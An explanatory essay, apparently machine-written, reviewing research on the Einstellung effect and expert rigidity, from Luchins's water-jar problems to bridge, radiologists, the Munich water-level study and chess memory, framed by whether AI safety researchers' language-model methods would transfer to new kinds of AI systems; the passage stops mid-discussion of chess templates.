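# Einstellung Effects and Expert Blind Spots in Problem Solving

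## The water-jar experiments and the question about AI safety researchers

The Einstellung effect, or mental set, is the failure to find a better solution to a problem because a familiar one has already come to mind. Psychologists have produced it in experiments since the 1940s, first with arithmetic puzzles and later with chess positions. The effect raises the question of whether AI safety researchers, who have mostly developed their skills on language models, will miss what a different kind of system needs.

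A language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict the next piece of text. Its developers then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Machine-learning safety researchers study how to make AI systems behave as intended, mainly by running experiments on existing models. A "new kind of AI system" means one whose design or way of learning differs enough from today's language models that methods built for them may not work on it. For example, a researcher who checks a model by reading its written reasoning could not use that method on a system that never put its reasoning into words.

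The evidence on this question starts a long way from AI, with jars of water.

### Luchins's eleven problems

Abraham Luchins, an American psychologist, published the experiment in 1942 under the title *Mechanization in Problem Solving*. Shulman's master's thesis, *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving* (1951), which includes an early history of the subject, traces the design to unpublished work that the psychologists Zener and Duncker did in Berlin between 1925 and 1930. They got people used to solving problems in one way, then gave them a problem with an obvious and simple solution, which most people overlooked. Psychologists at Würzburg, including Henry Watt, were already using the word *Einstellung*, German for a setting or an attitude, in the early 1900s to describe how a task readies the mind for one kind of response.

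Each of Luchins's problems gives the capacities of some jars, usually three, and a target amount of water to measure out. The jars have no markings, so the only way to measure is to fill a jar to the brim and pour from one into another. Participants worked on paper, adding and subtracting the capacities. The first problem is a demonstration, and the next five are practice problems that can all be solved by the same method.

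In the first of the five practice problems, jar A holds 21 quarts, jar B holds 127 and jar C holds 3, and the goal is to measure out 100 quarts. The solver fills B, then fills A from it, which leaves 106 quarts in B. The solver then fills C from B twice, emptying C in between, and 100 quarts remain. The method is B − A − 2C. By the fifth practice problem, it is the familiar solution, the well-practised method that comes to mind first.

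The full list of eleven is in Nihei's *同一問題による同一大学・同一学部学生の15年間の変化* (2006), a Japanese study of how students' answers to the same puzzle changed over fifteen years at one university.

| Problem | A | B | C | Amount wanted | Familiar solution (B − A − 2C) | Shorter solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, demonstration | 29 | 3 | none | 20 | does not apply | A − 3B |
| 2, practice | 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | works | none intended |
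| 3, practice | 14 | 163 | 25 | 99 | works | none intended |
| 4, practice | 18 | 43 | 10 | 5 | works | none intended |
| 5, practice | 9 | 42 | 6 | 21 | works | none intended |
| 6, practice | 20 | 59 | 4 | 31 | works | none intended |
| 7, two-solution | 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | works | A − C |
| 8, two-solution | 15 | 39 | 3 | 18 | works | A + C |
| 9, one-solution | 28 | 76 | 3 | 25 | fails | A − C |
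| 10, two-solution | 18 | 48 | 4 | 22 | works | A + C |
| 11, two-solution | 14 | 36 | 8 | 6 | works | A − C |

The test begins with problem 7, where the jars hold 23, 49 and 3 quarts and the target is 20. The familiar solution works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20. The optimal solution, meaning the better and less familiar one, is 23 − 3 = 20. In the familiar method, jar B contains 23 quarts after the first pour into C, the same amount that jar A holds when full, so the last step is also 23 − 3. Luchins called problems like this "critical", but "two-solution problems" is a plainer name, since both methods solve them.

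Problem 9 looks like the others, with jars that hold 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25. The familiar solution gives 76 − 28 − 6 = 42 instead of 25, and only 28 − 3 works. Luchins called this the "extinction" problem because he meant it to break the habit; this report calls it the one-solution problem. The last two problems can again be solved by either method, so they show whether the habit returns.

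The materials have flaws. Nihei points out that the first practice problem can also be solved as 127 − 9 × 3, and that problem 8 can be solved by filling jar C alone six times. Checking the arithmetic shows that problem 5 also has a shorter solution than the one it was supposed to teach, 9 + 2 × 6 = 21. The practice series was therefore a little less uniform than textbook accounts suggest, but none of these flaws would make the effect look larger than it is.

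### What Luchins found, and how much it varied

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet summarise the results in *Inflexibility of Experts* (2008), using a 1959 book by Luchins and Edith Luchins. Over 80% of participants missed the short method on the first two-solution problems and kept using the long one, and 64% failed the one-solution problem. In a control group that skipped the practice and began with the two-solution problems, only 5% failed the one-solution problem.

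Luchins thought habit had replaced thinking. He wrote in his 1942 monograph that "the habit masters the individual", a line that he and Edith Luchins quoted again in 1950 and that Psychology Software Tools reprints beside its computer version of the task.

The gap between 64% and 5% probably somewhat overstates how much practice with the familiar method hurt performance. Just before the one-solution problem, the control group had worked on two problems on which most people without practice find the short method. Working out that 23 − 3 = 20 is useful rehearsal for 28 − 3 = 25, so part of the gap comes from the control group's practice with the short method. A cleaner comparison would use a control group that saw the one-solution problem first.

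The figures also vary widely between groups. Luchins tested thousands of people of all ages. Shulman reports that one group of college freshmen used the long method in 77% of their answers to the first two two-solution problems, and still in more than 60% of their answers to the last two, after the one-solution problem should have broken the habit. The 1959 book compares schoolchildren under two conditions. In ordinary conditions, about 70% stuck to the familiar solution and 58% failed the one-solution problem. When Luchins told a class of 98 that the test was timed, that their principal would see the results and that younger children had been faster, only three solved the one-solution problem.

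Luchins also made a pencil-maze version in which a long zigzag path corresponds to B − A − 2C and a straight path to A − C. People tracing without a mirror took the zigzag on 71% of the first two-solution mazes, about as often as with the jars, but only 18% failed the maze that had no zigzag route. When people had to trace in a mirror, which is slow and irritating, the failure rate rose to 55%. Presumably, few people failed without the mirror because a straight line to the goal is easier to see than a subtraction.

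Results varied over time even within the same faculty of the same university. Nihei gave science students two two-solution problems, with the flaws repaired, after zero, two or four practice problems. In 1988, 69% of those with no practice used the short method on both, compared with 43% after two practice problems and 22% after four. By 2003, the three figures had fallen to 43%, 6% and 3%. Two practice problems in 2003 reduced use of the short method by a larger proportion than four had in 1988. Students with no practice had also become less likely to find the short method, so something about how students approached arithmetic before the experiment had changed.

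The direction of the effect is about as reliable as any finding in the psychology of problem solving. Its size depends on the person, the task and the pressure they are under, so no percentage from these studies would carry over to another kind of work.

### Why the design needs both test problems

A person who uses the long method on a two-solution problem gets the right answer and has not obviously done anything wrong. Shulman pointed out in 1951 that someone with a practised routine can finish such a problem in a few seconds, and that looking for a shortcut would probably take longer than the shortcut saves. Calling this "blindness", as Luchins did, assumes that a sensible person should want the shortest solution.

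That defence doesn't apply to the one-solution problem. The familiar solution gives 42 where the problem asks for 25, so a participant who writes down 42, or gives up, has failed to solve it. Only 5% of the control group failed, which shows that the problem is easy and that its difficulty doesn't explain the other participants' failures.

The one-solution problem would be weaker evidence by itself, because a person might fail it through confusion or lack of time. The two-solution problems just before it show that the person was using a method that worked, with no sign that anything was wrong. Bilalić and colleagues regard this lack of warning as the peculiar difficulty of the Einstellung effect. Most harmful carry-over from old habits makes performance worse, so people notice and correct it. On a two-solution problem the old method succeeds, so people have no reason to look further.

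Both cases have counterparts in safety research. A method built for language models might still work on a new kind of system, but less well than some alternative. A researcher who keeps using it then has a two-solution problem, and keeping it may be quite reasonable. The method might also fail outright, which would be harder to notice than in the jar experiments. A participant can see at once that the method gives 42 instead of 25, whereas a safety test that has stopped measuring anything can keep returning reassuring results.

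### More practice, stronger effect

Fifty practice problems might have a larger effect than five, or might make no difference. Luchins wrote that the number of practice problems beyond the first did not matter. Crooks and McNeil (2009) doubted this and tested it in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*.

The experiment began with 107 undergraduates. Ten were excluded because of errors in running the sessions, and another 16 because they already knew the puzzle. The remaining 81 sat at computers in separate cubicles and were randomly assigned to solve 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 practice problems. Everyone then solved two two-solution problems, one one-solution problem and two more two-solution problems, all taken from Luchins. Participants got faster with practice. Those given one practice problem took an average of 32 seconds to solve it, while those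 given 40 took an average of 18 seconds on the last one.

| Share of people who | No practice | 1 practice problem | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| used the short method on both of the first two-solution problems | 76% | 22% | 27% | 0% | 12% | 7% |
| solved the one-solution problem | 95% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 43% |
| used the short method on both of the later two-solution problems | 95% | 89% | 73% | 60% | 38% | 29% |

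Crooks and McNeil conclude that Luchins was wrong and that flexibility falls steadily as practice grows. On a combined score out of five, a straight line accounted for 71% of the variation between the groups. But the pattern differs between rows of the table. In the first row, a single practice problem causes nearly all the decline, and by ten problems hardly anyone uses the short method, so its use can't fall much further. On that measure Luchins was not far off. The one-solution row shows almost no harm up to ten problems and then a sharp drop, with more than half the people in the 40-problem group failing. A little practice is enough to make people use a method that works, but it seems to take much more before they cannot abandon one that has failed.

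These groups were small, with between 9 and 21 people in each, judging by the percentages. After five practice problems, 64% of Luchins's participants failed the one-solution problem, but none of Crooks and McNeil's did. Crooks and McNeil's students were older than many of Luchins's and worked alone rather than in a classroom with a teacher. Their instructions asked for accuracy as well as speed. Whatever the reason for the difference, the 64% figure, the more alarming of Luchins's two, holds up less well than the other.

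Another reason Crooks and McNeil went as high as 40 problems is that some theories of skill predict a U-shaped curve. Practice first makes people rigid, then makes the routine automatic, which frees attention they can use to reconsider it. They found no upturn. However, forty jar problems take perhaps twenty minutes, while a professional has years of practice on far more varied material. Bilalić and colleagues note that people who have solved a handful of jar problems can hardly count as experts. The experiment could not detect a rebound that comes after thousands of hours of practice.

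### Is it sensible to stop looking?

Shulman's remark about the few seconds saved has since become a formal theory. In *Reconstructing the Einstellung Effect*, Binz and Schulz (2022) rebuilt the data from the conditions Luchins reported, including time pressure, changes in the number of tasks, mixed task types, and instructions to pay more attention ("Don't be blind"). They showed that one model of economical decision-making could reproduce all of the effects.

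The idea behind it is resource-rationality. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) defines a strategy's resource-rationality as its benefit minus its costs, including the thinking it takes. The best strategy for a person is the one with the highest net value among those their brain can run.

An example with invented numbers shows why this can favour the long method. Suppose B − A − 2C takes 12 seconds to carry out and A − C takes 4, so the shortcut saves 8 seconds. Looking for a shortcut takes 6 seconds, whether or not there is one. If *p* is the chance of finding one, looking saves time on average only if 8*p* is greater than 6, so *p* must be above 75%. Someone who has done five practice problems and seen no shortcut in any of them could estimate *p* with Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule of thumb for estimating chances from a run of cases, and would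 get 1 in 7. The expected saving is then a little over one second, which is less than the six seconds spent looking, so this person should use the long method.

The calculation gives a different result for the one-solution problem. Suppose a correct answer is worth 60 seconds of effort to the participant. Once the familiar solution has visibly failed, searching is worthwhile whenever *p* is above 10%. Even after seven problems in which the participant noticed no shortcut, the same rule puts *p* at 1 in 9, or 11%, so the participant should search, but only just. If a correct answer were worth slightly less, or the search took slightly longer, giving up would be better.

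The model that Binz and Schulz use is richer than this. It rests on three principles: people prefer solutions that take little physical effort, they avoid heavy computation, and they learn what kind of problems their surroundings tend to produce. When the researchers removed any one of the three, the model could no longer reproduce the whole set of Luchins's results. Models of this family start with a prior preference for each method, learned from experience, and let thinking shift it towards whatever is most valuable, as far as time allows. In the usual formula, the chance of choosing method *m* is proportional to

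prior(*m*) × exp(β × value(*m*)),

where β is larger when there is more time to think. Let practice have left the familiar solution with a prior of 0.95 and the optimal one with 0.05, and let the optimal one be better by one unit. With very little time (β = 1) a person picks the optimal solution about 13% of the time. With plenty (β = 5) the figure is 89%. Preferences and payoffs are identical in the two cases, and time does all the work.

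This fits what experimenters see when they hurry people. *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time* (Ortega and Stocker, 2016) reports that volunteers solving combinatorial puzzles fell back on choices they had already learned as the time limits tightened. Luchins's terrified schoolchildren did much the same. In a 1950 experiment by the psychologist Milton Rokeach, which Shulman describes, participants' solutions were more rigid the less time they had between seeing a jar problem and writing the answer.

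A model that reproduces one researcher's results after the fact shows only that economical thinking could have produced them. There is also evidence against this explanation. If participants stick to the long method because a search is not worth the trouble, they should not be searching. But *Using position rather than color at the traffic light*, a paper on attention deficit disorder that reviews the jar studies, describes recordings of people thinking aloud in which they look for another method and keep starting from the wrong jar. Their eyes also stay on the parts of the problem that the old solution uses. A strong enough prior could explain this, since it can shape where a search begins as well as whether it begins. That would change the account, though, because people who search in the wrong place are wasting effort rather than saving it.

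Shulman's rats raise a related difficulty. He let ten hungry rats learn a short path to food, then used a harness to force each of them down a long zigzag path some fifty times. With the harness off, they kept taking the zigzag far more than they had before. They needed no search to find the shortcut, because they had already learned it, and it would have saved them actual running. (Fifty trips in a harness may have taught them that the short path was closed, so the case is not airtight.)

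Even so, if the economical account is mostly right, it explains why the effect is so common without treating people as foolish. It also implies that the danger comes when circumstances change. A prior tuned by experience to one run of problems works well until that run ends. After that, the harm it does depends on how serious a wrong answer is, and for a safety researcher a wrong answer may be much more serious than the seconds lost in the jar experiments. On this account, the researcher should therefore search longer, provided they know that circumstances have changed.

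### A poor test of personality

Around 1950 a number of psychologists tried to use the jars as a quick test for rigid personalities, reasoning that rigid people would cling to B − A − 2C. Shulman describes one study that tied clinging to insecurity and another that tied it to restricted interests and a limited imagination, as measured by inkblots. Luchins argued that the effect came from special factors in the situation and not from a general tendency in people, and in 1951 he published a critique of the use of his task as a test of rigidity. *Is Einstellung Rigidity a General Trait?* (Pitcher and Stacey, 1954) raised the same doubt.

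The test could do little to tell people apart, because four in five showed the effect and a score from a handful of similar problems is coarse. The situation also outweighed any differences between people, as the timed class of 98 shows. The different scores that researchers took from the task were inconsistent. In a 1950 thesis by Robert Harris, which Shulman summarises, people under emotional stress were more rigid on the one-solution problem, measured by how long they took to find the answer. But they used the familiar solution on the two-solution problem no more often than people who were at ease. If rigidity were one trait, stress should have affected both scores.

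Later work supports this. In *The Einstellung-effect. Theory and experiment*, Nizharadzei distinguishes at least two kinds of rigidity. One is motivational, includes the Einstellung effect and increases with anxiety. The other is intellectual, appears on problems that need a sudden insight, and is related to IQ but not to anxiety. Reviews that pool the jar task with other rigidity tests do report some links with age, intelligence and authoritarian attitudes, so individual differences may play some part, but they are a poor predictor of who will miss the short method on a given day.

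Wind (2013), in *Two text-based interventions on rigid problem solving in the water jugs test*, tested 76 people and found that age, sex, self-reported self-regulation and experience with puzzles did not predict rigidity on the jars. General experience with puzzles should be distinguished from recent practice, which had a large effect in Crooks and McNeil's study. There, solving a single practice problem minutes before the test cut the use of the short method from 76% to 22%.

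## The case that experience narrows what experts see

If one practice problem can keep most undergraduates from seeing a shortcut, twenty years in a profession might keep experts from seeing much more. The American psychologist Robert Sternberg argued along these lines in *Costs of Expertise* (1996), which Bilalić and colleagues quote as a summary of the view. Sternberg wrote that one drawback of expertise is rigidity: experts who are "entrenched in a point of view", or in their usual methods, find it hard to look at a problem in any other way.

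Thomas Kuhn had already made a similar argument about whole sciences in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He used "paradigm" for the theories, methods and model solutions that members of a field share. He wrote that the people who invent a new paradigm have almost always been "either very young or very new to the field whose paradigm they change". He reasoned that newcomers have had less practice with the old rules, so they are less committed to them and quicker to see when they have stopped working. By that reasoning, an older scientist who has just changed fields has the same advantage as a student.

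In both arguments, the harm comes from the skill itself, not from laziness or vanity. An experienced person recognises a situation at a glance, which triggers a familiar response. If the situation has changed in a way that isn't visible at a glance, the same response follows anyway. A beginner doesn't recognise the situation and so has to examine it. If this is right, beginners should sometimes do better than experts, at least for a while after a change.

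### How practice could make a method hard to stop

The proposed cause is automaticity. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Shiffrin and Walter Schneider distinguished slow, effortful controlled processing from automatic processing, which is fast and takes little effort. Schneider and two colleagues later added that an automatic process "is not under direct subject control", and the argument that expertise makes people rigid depends on this lack of control. Schneider and Fisk found in 1982 that automatic responses develop even when the practice material is only mostly consistent, and no profession offers material more consistent than that.

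Psychologists disagree about what changes in the mind during practice. In John Anderson's theory, ACT-R, a learner starts with facts and instructions and gradually turns them into rules of the form "in this situation, do that". Practice merges short rules into longer ones and strengthens those that have worked. Gordon Logan proposed in 1988 that practice instead fills memory with solved examples. A beginner works out each answer by a general method, and each solved problem leaves a trace in memory. When a similar problem comes up, the person retrieves these traces while also applying the general method, and uses whichever answer comes first.

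A small calculation with invented numbers shows how lopsided this race becomes. Suppose the general method always takes 10 seconds. A single trace takes 40 seconds on average to come to mind, but the time varies at random (following an exponential distribution). With *n* traces, the chance that at least one of them beats the general method is

1 − exp(−10*n*/40).

The figure rises from 22% with one trace to 71% with five, 92% with ten and 99% with twenty. The general method still works as well as before, but it rarely finishes.

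This differs from the economical account of the jar results, which holds that people stop looking because a search isn't worth the trouble. On that account, people should search harder when more is at stake. Higher stakes should help much less if the response is automatic, because the answer comes to mind before the person decides anything. Luchins's class of 98, who believed that their principal would see their results, had more at stake than usual and did worse. That looks like an automatic response, but the children also thought they were short of time, which would explain the result on either account.

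Automaticity could make experts rigid, but it could also make them more flexible, because a routine that runs by itself frees attention for other things, so the dispute has to be settled by observing experts.

### Bridge with a changed rule

In 1989, Peter Frensch and Sternberg had expert and novice bridge players play against a computer under altered rules. Surface changes affected how the game looked, while deep changes affected its structure. In normal bridge, each player puts down one card per round, called a trick, and the winner leads, or plays first, in the next. One deep change was a new rule about who leads.

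Pretz, Naples and Sternberg summarise the results in a chapter on how people define problems. When a surface rule changed, the experts played much better than the novices. When a deep rule changed, the experts' play deteriorated more "in the short run" than the novices' did. According to Bilalić and colleagues, novices suffered more from changes in appearance.

An older experiment suggests why. In 1981 Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser asked graduate students and undergraduates to sort physics problems into groups. The undergraduates grouped problems that looked alike, such as those with a spinning object, while the graduate students grouped them by the physical principle needed to solve them. Experts seem to build their schemas (the organised knowledge that guides what a person notices and does) around the deep structure of a field. Such a schema still works when only a problem's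 appearance changes, but it fails when the underlying principle changes.

In bridge, the winner of each trick leads the next, so strong players plan several tricks ahead around who will have the lead. If the rule about who leads changes, those plans no longer work. Novices who play one trick at a time don't make such plans, so the change disrupts their play less.

The main reply is that experts still outperformed novices in the modified game, as Frensch and Sternberg reported in 1991. If experts scored 80 under the normal rules and 60 under the new ones, while novices went from 40 to 35, the experts would lose four times as many points and still be far ahead. Part of the experts' larger loss may also be arithmetic, because the scores of people who play only a little better than chance cannot fall much. An expert would still be the better partner for the new game. The loss matters more to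 the experts themselves, who may go on trusting judgements that have become less reliable.

The experiment also differs from the jar problems in that the players knew the game had been modified, so they did not have to discover that their usual methods might fail. It therefore tested how people adjust to a change they know about, and an unannounced change could well cause more trouble.

### Word puzzles for baseball fans

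In *Expertise as mental set*, Wiley (1998) came closer to the mechanism of the Einstellung effect. The three experiments used a version of the Remote Associates Test, which the psychologist Sarnoff Mednick devised in 1962 to measure creativity. Each puzzle gives three words, and the solver has to find a fourth that makes a familiar phrase with each. For *plate*, *broken* and *shot*, the answer is *glass*.

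In one of Wiley's puzzles, people look for a word that goes with *plate*, *broken* and *shot*. Somebody who knows baseball is likely to think of *home* first, because the batter stands at home plate. *Home* also goes with *broken*, but not with *shot*. Wiley chose puzzles like this one so that baseball knowledge would point to a wrong answer, and people who knew more about baseball did worse on them.

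As in failures on one-solution problems, the solver can see that the familiar idea does not work, yet it still seems to keep them from thinking of others. General ability may not protect solvers much either. People with larger working memories usually do better on these puzzles, but later experimenters found no such advantage on the misleading items among people who knew a lot about baseball.

In *From deep to superficial categorization with increasing expertise*, Ormerod, Fritz and Ridgway (1999) suggested that results like Wiley's might be artefacts of tasks that undermine what experts are good at, and show only that "experts make poor novices". They also cited a 1984 experiment in which Beth Adelson showed programmers a flowchart and then asked questions about the program's code. Experts made fewer errors than novices when the flowchart and the question were equally abstract, but novices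 did better when an abstract flowchart came before a question about concrete steps. Ormerod and colleagues pointed out that novices already work by following code step by step.

This objection to generalizing from the results seems fair. Wiley chose puzzles on which baseball knowledge suggests wrong answers, so the experiments don't show how often knowledge misleads people at work. They do make it hard to argue that knowledge never interferes with the search for a solution.

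### The waitresses of Munich

The most striking evidence for this view came from *The Price of Expertise* (1995), in which Hecht and Proffitt gave 120 people in Munich a task that the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget had used with children. Participants saw a drawing of a glass tilted 50 degrees and held still above a table. They drew a line for the surface of the water, starting from a point marked on the side of the glass. Water stays level however the glass tilts, so the right answer is a horizontal line, and Hecht and Proffitt accepted anything within 5 degrees.

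The waitresses worked at the Oktoberfest, where they carried up to five one-litre mugs in each hand through a crowded hall. They and the bartenders had at least five years of experience.

| Group (20 people in each) | Average age | Number correct | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waitresses | 43 | 5 | 21.5° |
| Housewives | about 54 | 6 | 11.5° |
| Bartenders | 33 | 8 | 12° |
| Bus drivers | 49 | 15 | 1° |
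| Female students | about 25 | 13 | 2.75° |
| Male students | about 25 | 16 | 2.25° |

Hecht and Proffitt attributed the result to the way waitresses carry drinks. They avoid spills by keeping the liquid's surface nearly perpendicular to the sides of the glass, so they learn to judge it against the glass rather than the ground. Judging a line against a tilted frame biases people towards the tilt. In a 1948 experiment, people in a dark room who tried to set a rod upright inside a tilted frame set it leaning slightly in the direction of the frame. The waitresses' lines also leaned the same way as the glass. Some waitresses and bartenders would not believe the correct answer until the experimenter demonstrated it.

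The case had weak points from the start. The waitresses' average error did not differ significantly from the housewives', so much of the argument depended on the twenty bartenders and twenty bus drivers. Hecht and Proffitt also reported that errors increased with a waitress's years of service, with a correlation of 0.41, and took this as evidence against the idea that people who are bad at the task happen to become waitresses. With only twenty waitresses, that correlation is not statistically significant by the usual two-sided test.

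Two years later, *Experience and the Water-Level Task Revisited* (Vasta, Rosenberg and colleagues, 1997) found the opposite in North America. On two versions of the task, bartenders, waiters and waitresses were more accurate than salespeople and clerical workers of equivalent age, gender and education. This study also had only about twenty people in each group, so either result could have been due to chance.

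Tenney, Rochford and colleagues (2026) repeated the Munich study with a much larger sample in *A Replication Examining Occupational Experience and Performance on the Water-Level Task*. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, and one of the original researchers helped them recreate the materials. They tested 407 people and kept 370 for the analysis: 200 servers and bartenders, and 170 students and bus drivers with no experience of serving drinks. The average error was 9.2 degrees for the experienced group and 9.5 for the inexperienced group. In the experienced group, 59% answered correctly, compared with 51% in the inexperienced group, a difference that chance could easily produce.

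The 1995 gap was 0.67 standard deviations in favour of the inexperienced group, while the new one is 0.02 in favour of the experienced group. The new sample was large enough to detect a gap of the original size more than 99% of the time. Nearly all of the inexperienced group were students, who did well in 1995, so if anything the comparison favoured the original finding.

Tenney and colleagues also watched the servers at work and doubted the proposed cause. The servers seemed more concerned with getting the heavy mugs to the table quickly than with avoiding spills. Working conditions may have been different thirty years ago, but carrying beer probably has little or no effect on how people draw water.

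That removes the best-known case of experience making people worse. Researchers have cited the 1995 and 1997 studies more than 230 times in total, and Tenney and colleagues note that many cite only the first. Erik Dane's 2010 paper on cognitive entrenchment, the theory that expertise makes a person's schemas stable and so harder to change, also cites only the first. Dane's theory has other support, but it should not rely on the finding about waitresses.

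### Radiologists and the gorilla

The phrase "expert blind spot" also covers failures that do not involve a familiar solution. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans of lungs for nodules, small round growths that can be cancer. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule into the last scan. Twenty radiologists did not report it, though eye-tracking showed that twelve of those twenty had looked straight at it.

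Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in plain view because one's attention is on something else. It differs from what happens on a two-solution problem, where people stop looking for a better answer once they have a good-enough one. The radiologists had no rival answer in mind and were still searching, but for something else.

Experience did not seem to be the cause either. Drew, Võ and Wolfe gave the same task to 25 people without medical training, and none of them saw the gorilla, compared with four of the 24 radiologists. That difference is too small to show that training helps, but it doesn't show that training does harm.

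Radiologists might fairly object that finding a gorilla in a lung scan is not their job, so Lauren Williams, Ann Carrigan and colleagues used real abnormalities in *The Invisible Breast Cancer* (2021). Fifty radiologists checked scans for lung cancer, and the last scan also showed a 9.1-centimetre breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Two-thirds missed the mass, and 30% missed the lymph nodes. When the researchers asked another 30 radiologists to look for a wider range of abnormalities, only 3% missed the mass and 10% missed the nodes. Experience did not predict which radiologists missed the abnormalities.

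The instruction therefore had a far larger effect than career experience, and one sentence was enough to undo most of the damage. These results are good evidence that a narrow assignment limits what people see, but they do little to show that experience does.

Better support comes from a 1988 memory experiment that Wiley describes. Expert radiologists remembered the abnormal features of X-rays better than novices did, but were noticeably worse at recognising normal X-rays they had already seen. Training seems to have changed what they took in. The experts had learned what to ignore, which helps in ordinary diagnosis. It would become a problem if a new disease appeared in features that radiologists had learned to treat as normal, but the experiment did not test this.

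### Teachers who know too much algebra

In education research, an expert blind spot is an expert's mistaken belief about how other people learn. For *Expert Blind Spot Among Preservice Teachers* (2003), Mitchell Nathan and Anthony Petrosino asked 48 trainee teachers how they thought pupils learn algebra. Trainees who had studied more advanced mathematics were more likely to believe that pupils must master equations before they can solve story problems.

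Pupils actually do better on story problems than on the matching equations. Suppose a waiter works three hours, gets 9 euros in tips and goes home with 48 euros in total. A pupil can find the hourly wage by subtracting the tips and dividing by three, without ever having seen 3*x* + 9 = 48. Someone fluent in algebra sees the equation as the simple version and the story as the same problem with words added, but a beginner has to learn the notation first.

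The teacher in this case misjudges how the problem looks to someone without the same schema, but can still solve it and hasn't overlooked a better solution. Experts can also misjudge their own understanding. Wiley cites a 1987 study in which physics and music experts understood texts in their own field better than other people did, but overestimated how well they had understood them.

These findings are a reason for caution about relying on experts to judge what is hard or how much they know. They provide little evidence about whether experts can find a new method when they need one, and counting them as cases of the Einstellung effect would make the evidence for it look broader than it is.

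### Are these people experts at the task?

Bilalić and colleagues object that the bridge, baseball and beer experiments all tested people outside the field in which they were expert. They argue that waitresses' skill at serving drinks is different from judging the angle of a surface, that knowing baseball has no bearing on Mednick's puzzles, and that bridge with a new rule is a new game in which nobody is yet an expert. They conclude that none of this justifies saying that experts are inflexible in their own field. In their own experiments, which tested chess players on chess problems, the strongest players were the least affected.

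This objection works as a reply to Sternberg's general statement, because a different game reveals little about how rigid a bridge master is at bridge. But a game that keeps most of the old rules and alters one is a very good way to study what happens to experts when their field changes. The objection doesn't apply there, since the effect of the change is what the experiment is meant to test.

The modified bridge game kept the cards, the partnerships and most of what a good player knows, so old knowledge was largely useful and only partly misleading. In the baseball puzzles, old knowledge was useless, and Wiley designed them so that it would mislead. Real changes in a field are presumably more like the bridge case, where experts' performance fell more than novices' but was still better.

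The objection does not apply to one study. Wiley describes a 1991 experiment in which Garry Marchant and colleagues had accountants and novices read about a tax law that disqualified certain standard business deductions. The expert accountants were less likely than the novices to apply the new information correctly. Tax rules change often, and keeping up with them is part of an accountant's work, so the experiment tested the experts within their own field. However, this is a single result, and the waitress example is a reason not to rely heavily on one.

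Kuhn's claim is harder to connect to these findings, because most of the participants were experts only by comparison with people who knew less. Chi (2006), in *Two Approaches to the Study of Experts' Characteristics*, distinguishes such comparisons from the study of exceptional people, such as the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, and Kuhn was writing about the exceptional people.

A safety researcher who switches from language models to a new kind of AI system is in roughly the bridge player's position, except that nobody tells the researcher which rules have changed. A new interface would be a surface change, but a system that never puts its reasoning into words would be a deep change for a researcher whose methods depend on reading that reasoning. If the bridge result carries over, the deep change would hurt the experienced researcher's performance more than a beginner's, though the experienced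 researcher might well still perform better.

How much flexibility experts lose may also depend on what they have practised. Ormerod and colleagues compared mathematics teachers with people who had similar teaching backgrounds but also designed exam questions. Each participant sorted twelve exam questions into groups, then re-sorted them in new ways until they could think of no more. The 20 teachers found 3.5 ways on average and the designers 4.2 (the paper gives the number of designers as both 14 and 15). All 19 teachers who sorted by mathematical topic did so first, while only nine designers started with topic.

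The difference is less than one extra way of sorting, and sorting cards is quite different from solving a problem. But in an earlier study, Ormerod and Fritz found something similar in how people wrote exercises for English-language textbooks. Experienced teachers who were new to writing exercises started from one standard format, often borrowed from popular textbooks, and filled it in. The specialist writers developed several ideas far enough to see whether each was feasible before choosing one.

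## The case that greater expertise makes people more flexible

Most researchers who study how people become experts expect the opposite of what Sternberg and Kuhn described. They think training gives a person more responses to choose from and a better sense of when each one applies, so a very strong expert should be less likely to get stuck in a routine than a moderately strong one. The best-known supporters of this view include the Swedish psychologist Anders Ericsson and Fernand Gobet, a Swiss psychologist and international chess master.

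Ericsson (2006) distinguishes expert performance from everyday skill. In everyday activities, people want to reach a satisfactory level quickly, and then they perform almost automatically and stop improving. Expert performers resist this automaticity and keep building more complex mental representations of the task, which gives them more control over what they do. If Ericsson is right, the argument from automaticity applies mainly to people who have stopped improving, some of whom have decades of experience.

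Some evidence supports this kind of control. Bilalić and colleagues point out that skilled typists stop within a couple of keystrokes of noticing an error, and that expert table tennis players still adjust the bat in the last 150 milliseconds of the ball's flight. But the typist has noticed a mistake and the player can see the ball, while someone working on a two-solution problem gets no such signal to change course. The examples therefore give the argument only limited support.

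### Chunks and templates

Gobet's version of the argument comes from research on chess memory. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed players a position from an unfamiliar game for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it on another board. A grandmaster placed 93% of the pieces correctly, and a good club player barely half. According to Saariluoma (2001), in *Chess and content-oriented psychology of thinking*, the difference between strong and weak players practically disappears when experimenters scatter the pieces at random, so grandmasters do not simply have better memories.

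*Expert Memory* (Gobet, 1998) compares four explanations. The oldest is the chunking theory that William Chase and Herbert Simon published in 1973. A chunk is a familiar group of pieces that a chess player remembers as one unit, such as a king behind its pawns. Short-term memory holds about seven items, so a beginner can hold about seven pieces and a master about seven groups. To find the right chunk, the mind runs a series of tests on the position, each taking about a hundredth of a second. The chunk it reaches can bring a suitable move to mind. Simon and a colleague estimated that a grandmaster knows between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks.

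In Chase and Simon's theory, players held a briefly seen position in short-term memory, so half a minute of another task should have erased it. When Neil Charness tested this in 1976, recall fell by only 6 to 8%. Gobet and Simon therefore added templates to the theory, which are large chunks with slots for the details that vary. In a familiar opening, the pawns might form the fixed core, with slots for where a particular bishop stands and which plan suits the position. Learning a new chunk takes about eight seconds, but filling a slot takes a second or less, so a master can store a whole position at a glance.

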